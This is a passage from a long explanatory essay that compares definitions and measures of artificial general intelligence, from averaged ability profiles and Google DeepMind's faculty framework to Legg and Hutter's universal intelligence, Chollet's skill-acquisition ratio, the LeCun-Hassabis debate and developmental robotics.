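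Khoja and Hiscott think this is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary engineering to close the others. In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, and a model must earn more than half of them to pass 95%, so his forecast is partly about learning.

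### Averages and weakest links

The total is an ordinary average of the ten domain scores. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage would score (9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero. If the system's memory storage score rose to 10%, its ordinary average would rise to 91% and its geometric mean to 79%.

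Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets a high score in one domain make up for a very low score in another. His alternative averages the results of a range of methods, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores most. On this measure GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. These figures depend on how he handles zeros, however. A single zero would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0%, and a replacement a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the match may be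 a coincidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues use an ordinary average of domain scores, but they also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that the full system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". Taken literally, these remarks imply that a system's total should be its lowest domain score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide thirty points of real improvement. The average shows that improvement but doesn't reflect how much the weakest domain limits the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

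The choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because all these rules give 100% only when every domain is at 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for that score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, also interprets this definition as excluding any system with an uneven profile. The rule does matter when people use the total to say how far off AGI is, as Khoja and Hiscott do when they call GPT-5 roughly halfway there.

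The weakest-link rule also gives wrong results when applied to people. An educated woman who has been deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, so a rule that took her lowest score would put her general intelligence close to zero. Losing the ability to form lasting memories is far more disabling, because so many other abilities depend on it. This is a reason to give memory storage more weight than hearing, or to require it regardless of other strengths. Such a requirement would bring the definition close to one based on learning.

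### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) avoids the averaging problem by giving no overall score. It uses brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments, as well as test scores, to identify ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Learning and memory are separate so that testers can distinguish a system that never learns a new skill from one that learns it and then forgets it. Speed is not a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but Google DeepMind recommends measuring it throughout.

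Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some everyday work.

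Comparing a system with real people is better than using thresholds that researchers set themselves. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are related, so the true share is higher, but a system with that profile would still be more evenly capable than most of the sample.

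The two schemes also treat tools differently. Google DeepMind's team would test a product as a whole, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model without them. The team accepts the awkward consequence that a model appears more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person would if tested with a calculator. A system that relied on a contortion could therefore do well on DeepMind's framework and score zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules.

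The framework came with no scores for actual systems, and its sample profiles are hypothetical. Good tests were especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes how he and a partner won the executive-functions track with Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time, called this "a critical mistake" in its output, and kept building.

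Turn Bench illustrates inflexible planning clearly, but it falls far short of the protocol. Its human baseline was five people, who all found the games trivial, and zxsimon doubts that a good score would carry over to practical work. According to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech, members of the Kaggle community dismissed another winner, one of the four grand-prize entries, as "blatant AI slop". The competition produced new tests, but collecting the representative human baselines that the framework calls for is a much larger task.

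### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Psychologists trust a short memory test because they have seen how people's scores on it relate to their other abilities and to the rest of their lives. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is probably also good at following a complicated argument. We can't assume the same of a language model, which has the digits in its context. Ernest Davis's warning about professional exams applies here too, since psychological tests were designed only for humans. A model may pass a test in a way that has little to do with the ability the test is named after.

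Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices strongly predict how people do on other mental tests, but that this may not be true of AI systems. So they give on-the-spot reasoning the same ten points as everything else and treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning. This is sensible, but they also call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and that validation consists largely of correlations among people. Once they set those correlations aside, the theory still provides a well-tested checklist of human abilities, but no longer provides evidence that the ten domains are the right way to divide up a machine. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that some human faculties may not matter in artificial systems, and that such systems may have others that people lack.

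Researchers can check whether AI scores have the same structure as human ones. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated language models like people taking a set of tests. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all of five main benchmarks, he calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. On this evidence, language models have a stronger general factor than humans.

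Much of that strength arises because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell to 77%. In a separate analysis by period, using four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers mostly improved their models by making them larger. It was 80% over the following six months and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The last figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer describes his results as provisional. Still, the decline makes sense, because training specially for mathematics should weaken the link between mathematics scores and the others.

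The general factor has at least two possible explanations. It might reflect a single capacity that the models use for every task, or it might arise because they trained on much the same text and their developers all tried to raise the same scores. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about *g* for a century. Krakauer reports an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They concluded that it looked more like achievement, the knowledge a person gains from schooling, than like the ability to reason about new problems.

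Krakauer infers that AI development is not heading towards AGI, because the scores are spreading out along more dimensions, whereas general intelligence should make them more correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that their definition does not need a general factor. A correlation between benchmarks describes a population of models, while the definition applies to one system at a time. If every model had full marks in all ten domains, their scores would not vary, and there would be no factor to find. Krakauer's five main benchmarks also cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. They omit vision, hearing and lasting memory, which account for 20 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed.

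His results are more damaging to the common shortcut of testing a model on a few things and assuming that the rest will follow. GPT-5's profile alone shows the risk, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. If the correlations keep weakening, testers will have to examine every ability separately, which makes Google DeepMind's expensive protocol easier to justify.

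## AGI as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Even a complete profile of a system's abilities does not show whether it can solve unfamiliar problems. A model may get full marks in mathematics because its developer trained it on a million problems much like those in the test. Some researchers therefore count performance only on tasks that are new to the system. Their definitions fall between the two families because they are based on results, like competence definitions, but use tasks on which a system can do well only by learning. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest measure of this kind in 2007. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed another in 2019 and built a benchmark on it.

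### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted one scale of intelligence for people, dogs, robots and programs. In *Universal Intelligence*, they condensed dozens of earlier definitions into the single statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

The agent, written π, chooses actions, and the environment, μ, is what it acts on. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent then responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing how many heads come up. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, which the agent can find out only by watching the results. Rewards let the same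 framework cover almost any goal. For example, a tester interested in chess can reward wins.

The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect, averaged over everything that chance might bring. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They write E for the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. E is infinite, so they cannot give every environment the same weight, and they choose to give simpler ones more. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight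 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum over every environment in E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

If E contained only two environments, one described in 3 bits and the other in 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A, which scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other, would have a weighted total of 0.9/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.125.

| | Score in the 3-bit environment | Score in the 5-bit environment | Υ | Plain average |
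|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.75 |

Agent B has the better plain average but the lower Υ, because the 3-bit environment counts four times as much as the other.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on their measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is an extra assumption, because the mathematics requires only that the weights keep the sum finite, and many other sets of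 weights would do that.

An agent has to learn in order to score well, because nobody tells it which environment it is in. For example, one environment might reward only moving left and another only moving right, though the two look the same at the start. An agent that always moves left gets all the reward in one and none in the other, while an agent that tries both moves and keeps to the rewarded one does well in both. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do very well in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would fail nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a very crude learning program, which keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This program still misses some easy patterns, such as when an environment rewards the agent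 only for doing something different from its previous action. A program that also remembers its last two turns would find that pattern and score higher.

Learning here means only that experience improves the agent's later actions. Legg and Hutter put no conditions on what happens inside the agent, so a model that adapts within its context would qualify, as would one whose weights change. They accept that an impossibly large look-up table, with a good action stored for every possible history, would also qualify.

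No computer can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) would require ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs may never stop, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually finish and produce the right description. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments, with a substitute for K that also counts a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness work on turning the definition into a practical test, a task they call "not straightforward".

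The measure also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. If another language needed 5 bits for the 3-bit environment and 3 bits for the 5-bit one, agent A would score 0.078 and agent B 0.141, so B would rank higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language can reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the language is simple, but they had no full solution. The choice of language can therefore affect the ranking, as the choice of tasks can in a competence definition, though few people would have a motive to rig the language.

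Υ is a scale, and Legg and Hutter do not say what score would make a machine an AGI. The human score would be hard to use as the threshold because nobody knows what it is. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, so Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

### Why skill alone is poor evidence

As Davis warned, a good score is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces the difference to where the skill came from. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, whereas Deep Blue's makers built in knowledge of it. Chollet argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in such knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice.

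Chollet describes a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, along with a good move for each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its store and makes the same move. With unlimited practice data, the program could master the game, but the practice would not improve its ability to cope with anything else.

The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet replies that this familiar complaint about critics confuses a process with its product. Researchers use intelligence to create a chess program, and the program is the product. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills. A high score on a known test is therefore weak evidence of intelligence until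 someone reports how much prior knowledge and training data the developers gave the system.

### Chollet's ratio

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors (what it knows before it meets the task) and its experience of the task. For a single task, his formula amounts to this:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

He multiplies the result by the value of the task and averages over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also averages over the courses of training the system might go through, counting as zero any that don't bring it to the required skill.

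Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty against the shortest program that would solve the task. A system's priors are the share of that solution it starts with. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that succeeds in training. The difficulty is zero if that program also works in the final test, because the test then requires nothing new.

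One of Chollet's examples shows how the simplest program can fail. A system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that numbers above zero are true. The next number, −0.1, is labelled "true", so the rule is wrong. A program that had kept both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. This casts some doubt on Legg and Hutter's confidence in simple explanations, but it is one example, and the short rule would have been right if Chollet had labelled −0.1 "false".

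Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar strategy game and both reach a skill of 80 points. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5, so the numerator of the ratio is 40 for each. Both start with knowledge worth 8 hours of practice. One needs 2 more hours to reach 80 points, and the other needs 1,000.

- The quick learner scores 40 ÷ (8 + 2) = 4.
- The slow learner scores 40 ÷ (8 + 1,000), or about 0.04.

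The two learners would get equal scores on a test of skill alone, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner is about a hundred times as intelligent. If the quick learner's developer had secretly built in knowledge worth 998 hours, and the slow learner had started with nothing, both would score 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. The quick learner would score even lower in the full formula, because less of the game would be new to a system that already knew so much about it.

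Hours are only a rough measure of experience. Two hours with a good teacher may provide more relevant information than a hundred hours of aimless play, and Chollet does not count repetition that teaches a system nothing new. His formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. However, testers can design tasks for which people and machines start with similar relevant knowledge. Chollet's original benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes expecting objects to persist and agents to pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and simple geometry.

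Chollet acknowledges that the range of tasks and the values assigned to them are subjective. He recommends tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones people can currently assess meaningfully. His measure is therefore still open to dispute over who chooses the tasks.

Chollet disagrees most sharply with Legg and Hutter about a machine that is prepared in advance for every situation. The giant look-up table would have a very high Υ but would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because it has nothing left to learn. If such a table could exist, the low score wouldn't matter to its owner. But real systems are prepared for only some situations, and Chollet's ratio is a better guide to how they will cope with the rest than their record on familiar tasks.

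The ratio is therefore a good guide to one important part of intelligence, though perhaps not to all of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. For example, an elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still reason superbly about a difficult case.

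### The ARC Prize definition

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, continues his series of benchmarks. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn "any skill a human can" at least as efficiently as people do. This turns Chollet's scale into a threshold, with people setting both the range of skills and the required efficiency. The definition is strictly about learning, so a machine could meet it while having almost no skills yet.

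No finite test can cover "any skill." The foundation describes its benchmarks as a way to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, so a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in the latest benchmark. The foundation does not call it AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended.

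Counting actions measures how much experience of the game a player needs. It leaves out earlier experience, such as a model's pre-training or a human player's childhood, whereas Chollet's ratio would count whatever part of that experience helped with the game. Instead of counting it, the foundation tries to design games in which prior knowledge gives little advantage, which works only to the extent that the games are unlike anything in the training data.

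### No free lunch

All these definitions assume that a system can be general to some degree. Critics who deny this often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose that a program sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for four of them: 000, 100, 011 and 111. A program that always predicts the opposite digit is right for the other four. No rule can be right for more than four, and neither program is better than the other unless some sequences are more likely than others.

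In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies which tasks are likely. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation to new tasks and the ability to transfer what was learned. Whether a system satisfies them depends on the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how testers score performance, and how much computing power, time and data the system may use. He proves that the same system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. His proof compares a mix consisting entirely of a task the system does well with one consisting entirely of a task it does badly. He also shows that the highest average score a system can guarantee across every possible mix is its score on its worst task.

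Majumdar is right that a claim of AGI is incomplete without a stated mix of tasks, but people can fix this by stating one. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the mix of town and motorway driving, so manufacturers state the mix. His theorem does not show that a system must fail on the mix of tasks people care about.

He goes further and argues that AGI is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI. His proof supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 1%. The system would fall short only after about 4% of the mix was replaced with tasks it cannot do. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system already at the limit, and a system that fails at none of the tasks is not fragile in this way.

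Legg and Hutter had answered the no-free-lunch objection in 2007 by pointing out that the theorems give every problem equal weight, while their measure Υ does not. They allowed that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of the physical world make some problems far more common than others. He still rejects universal intelligence as a goal, because he thinks any useful measure needs a definite range of tasks. The theorems show that every learner depends on assumptions about its world, but not that a learner with good assumptions about our world has to be narrow.

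### Whether general intelligence exists

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects on different grounds. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American for its article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children's minds are changing so fast that they learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. She thinks machines face similar trade-offs.

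Her example is good evidence that one mind cannot be at its best in every respect at once, so it counts against a definition that requires a system to be the best possible learner and the best possible planner. It is a much weaker objection to a definition that requires only human-level ability, since most adults can plan a holiday and also learn a new card game. A machine could also combine a part that changes quickly with a part that stays stable.

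In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, at which he says people "suck" because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory. Fast Company (2025) quotes him arguing on the same podcast that we seem general to ourselves because we can only think of problems we are able to grasp.

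Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this because they are approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also called it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

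LeCun's chess example shows that people play far below the best possible level, which is a limit on their performance rather than their generality. Millions of people have learned to play a game that evolution did not prepare them for, which is some evidence of generality even if they play it badly. Chollet has better examples of specialisation. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers ask for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can also fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. The tasks in each comparison are mathematically similar, so the sharp drop in performance suggests that human abilities depend on the kind of space people live in.

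LeCun's argument about problems we cannot imagine is harder to assess, because nobody can give an example. A count of possibilities supports it. There are 2^100 black-and-white pictures on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, and 2^(2^100) ways to sort them into two groups. No brain could represent more than a minute fraction of those ways, but nearly all of them follow no pattern, and no machine could store them either. The count therefore rules out universal intelligence for every physical system, but it does not settle whether people are general in the more modest sense that Hassabis had in mind.

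Hassabis's own criterion is too easy to meet in one respect. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and with enough memory it could run any program, yet nobody thinks a laptop with only a spreadsheet installed is generally intelligent. Running any program is much easier than discovering the right one from experience, and Hassabis offers no evidence that brains or AI models could discover all of them. His remark about the 747 is more persuasive because it concerns something people have actually done. Chollet agrees with both sides. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved on the savanna and can still climb Everest and swim the Channel, but would not survive in most of the universe.

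By this stage the two men disagreed more about whether "general" was the right word for human beings than about human beings themselves. LeCun's idea of intelligence is also close to Chollet's. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that LeCun thinks people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, rather than through accumulated knowledge or skills.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

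In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one other colleague propose a replacement for AGI. They say researchers should aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect world models to help, but their definition does not require any particular design.

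Goldfeder and colleagues reject existing definitions of AGI because each fails at least one of three tests: the goal must be achievable, the definition consistent, and progress measurable. They argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because human abilities are not general. This objection is mostly about the name. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains would be just as clear, and as hard to satisfy, without the word "general" in the title. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when they set the goal of a whole field, and that measuring AI against humans may lead researchers to neglect valuable tasks no person can do, which is a fair reason to want a wider goal.

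One objection to Legg and Hutter's definition is that it is not achievable, because no machine with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But their measure, Υ, doesn't require an agent to be strong in all of them. It gives every agent a score, and these scores can be useful even if no agent can reach the maximum.

Their case for specialisation rests on better evidence. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold achieved its results in predicting protein structures because it was designed and trained for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. They also note that some large models already send different inputs to different specialised parts of the network. A single system could therefore do both tasks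 by containing a specialist for each, so the argument is about how to build capable systems and does not show that one system cannot have a very wide range.

The new goal is in some ways more ambitious than the one it replaces. An AGI in the ARC Prize Foundation's sense has to learn as efficiently as a person, whereas a superhuman adaptable intelligence has to become better than people at any human task it takes on. It does not have to master all those tasks at once, and one copy could specialise in proteins and another in laundry, which makes the goal easier to reconcile with finite resources.

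Speed of learning is easier to measure than universal intelligence, but it has two weaknesses. A system that already knew most of a task would appear to learn it quickly, and Chollet included priors in his formula to correct for this. Testers also still have to decide which tasks to time. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", but deliberately leave the word undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible meanings.

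The speed at which a system learns a skill is also a poor guide to whether the skill lasts. A system could learn each new job within an hour, forget it by the evening, and still score very well on speed. Chollet's formula has a similar gap because, for simplicity, he assumes that the system starts afresh with every task, although he says his framework could be extended to learning over a lifetime. Legg and Hutter's measure does reward memory, but only within a single environment. Someone who hires an assistant for several years cares a great deal whether she retains what she learns in the first month and whether it makes the next thing easier to learn.

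## AGI as a machine that develops from its own history

Some researchers centre their account of intelligence on how a learner accumulates skills, using old ones to acquire harder ones. In their view, a generally intelligent machine has to develop its abilities over its own history, without a designer preparing it for each task. Alan Turing proposed such a machine before the field of AI had a name, but he treated development as a way to build an intelligent machine, not as part of the definition.

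### The child machine

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing compared a baby's cortex to an "unorganised machine" that training could organise. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) proposed simulating a child's mind first, partly because he wanted a faster method than writing the whole program by hand. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion, if none of their work was discarded.

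Turing wrote that an adult mind is shaped by its initial state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. A programmer would have to write only the initial state. Turing hoped this would be easy, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teaching the machine would then take about as much work as teaching a human child. He wrote almost nothing about experience other than education, which became much more important to later researchers.

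Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it, whereas evolution depends on chance mutations.

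Some of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely, much as in the reinforcement training of today's models. But Turing saw that these signals carry little information. A teacher who can signal only yes or no needs at least ten signals to single out one word from a list of 1,024, while one who can speak needs only to say it. Turing pictured a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore also wanted the machine to have "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

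Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

### A program written before its tasks are known

Fifty years later, a group of computer scientists, neuroscientists and psychologists took up the second suggestion. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, published in *Science* in 2001 by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, described how to build a robot that people could raise. Their approach belongs to the field now called developmental robotics.

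They contrasted it with the usual method, in which an engineer starts with a task, decides how to represent it, and writes a program around that representation. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to sort parcels and decides it should record each parcel's size, weight and postcode. The robot may learn to use those three facts very well, but it has nowhere to record that a parcel is leaking. Weng and colleagues would count it as a learning machine, but not a developing one.

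In autonomous development, the engineer designs a body and a developmental program, then switches the robot on. People teach it in real time, through its own sensors and movements. The engineer does not know which tasks the robot's future owners will choose, so the program has to create its own representations of them. The robot must also learn while it acts, and learn simple skills before the complex ones that depend on them, such as holding a pen before writing.

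Weng and colleagues argued that building a machine that develops should be easier in the long run than programming one task at a time, although it sounds harder. The light reaching a single camera pixel depends on the lighting, the object's shape and surface, the angle of view and the type of camera. Anyone who programs vision by hand has to study all of these. Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence* calls abilities such as vision and speech "too muddy to program effectively". A developmental program needs only general methods for finding regularities in signals.

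Weng and colleagues cited an experiment on ferrets as support for this. When researchers connected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory pathway early in life, the auditory cortex developed a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to do visual tasks with it. This is good evidence that the same principles of development can serve both sight and hearing, but it doesn't show that those principles are simple enough for a person to write down.

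The early robots learned in the intended way, though they did not learn very much. After people pushed a robot called SAIL along the corridors of a large building, it could find its own way through similar corridors using two video cameras. It also learned to recognise toys and reach for them after people showed it the toys and guided its hand. A human "robot-sitter" could also let it explore and press a "good" or "bad" button in response. SAIL still needed a good deal of teaching, but it was autonomous in the sense that nobody had to rewrite its program for each new lesson.

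### Choosing what to practise

Children also practise things no adult has asked them to learn. They bang a spoon on a table, drop it, and eventually lose interest. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris wanted a robot to choose its own activities in a similar way. Researchers call this kind of drive intrinsic motivation because the reward comes from the activity itself.

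One simple method is to reward the robot for finding things it cannot predict. But it would then watch television static for ever, because static never becomes predictable. If the designer rewards accurate predictions instead, the robot can do very well by staring at a wall. The mechanism that Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, in *The Playground Experiment*, call Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity avoids both problems by rewarding learning progress. The robot predicts what each action will cause and records how wrong it was. For each kind of activity, it then compares its recent errors with its earlier ones:

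learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

With some invented figures, a robot might face this choice:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staring at a wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hitting a hanging toy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The robot would choose the toy. Once it could predict the toy's movements well, its errors would stop falling, so its learning progress would drop to zero and it would move on. It also has to try other activities at random now and then to find out whether it can now learn something it once failed to learn.

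Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, tested the mechanism on a robot on a baby's play mat with objects to manipulate. The robot's activities became more complex in recognisable stages, although nobody had programmed their order. In a related experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, put a robot among objects, only some of which could communicate. It explored the ordinary objects first and later turned to vocal exchanges, though its designers had given it no specific drive to communicate.

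These experiments show that a robot can set its own curriculum, which partly answers the complaint that machines learn only what people prepare for them. But the researchers chose the robot's movements and sensors, and they put something worth learning within reach. A robot on a play mat eventually runs out of things to learn, and its progress there doesn't show how it would manage in a city.

### Wang's definition of intelligence

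Turing, Weng and Oudeyer mainly asked how to build a developing machine. Pei Wang, who took charge of the AGI field's journal, made this kind of learning part of the definition. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Whether a system's knowledge and resources are "insufficient" depends on the problems it has to deal with. Its knowledge is sufficient if it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are sufficient if it has the time and memory the procedure needs. A computer sorting a list of names usually has enough of both, while a nurse in charge of a hospital ward at night often doesn't have enough of either. Her situation meets all three of Wang's conditions for an intelligent system.

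- **Finite.** The system has limited speed and memory, and must manage them itself. The nurse can't be at every bedside.
- **Real-time.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless. Patients call while she is busy with someone else.
- **Open.** Nothing restricts the content of what the system may have to deal with, as long as it arrives in a form the system can take in. A patient may have symptoms the nurse has never seen, or that contradict what she believed an hour ago.

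Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" is the idea that people make decisions with limited knowledge and time. Wang's conditions are stricter because they also require openness, so a system cannot cope with its limits by accepting only the tasks it knows how to do.

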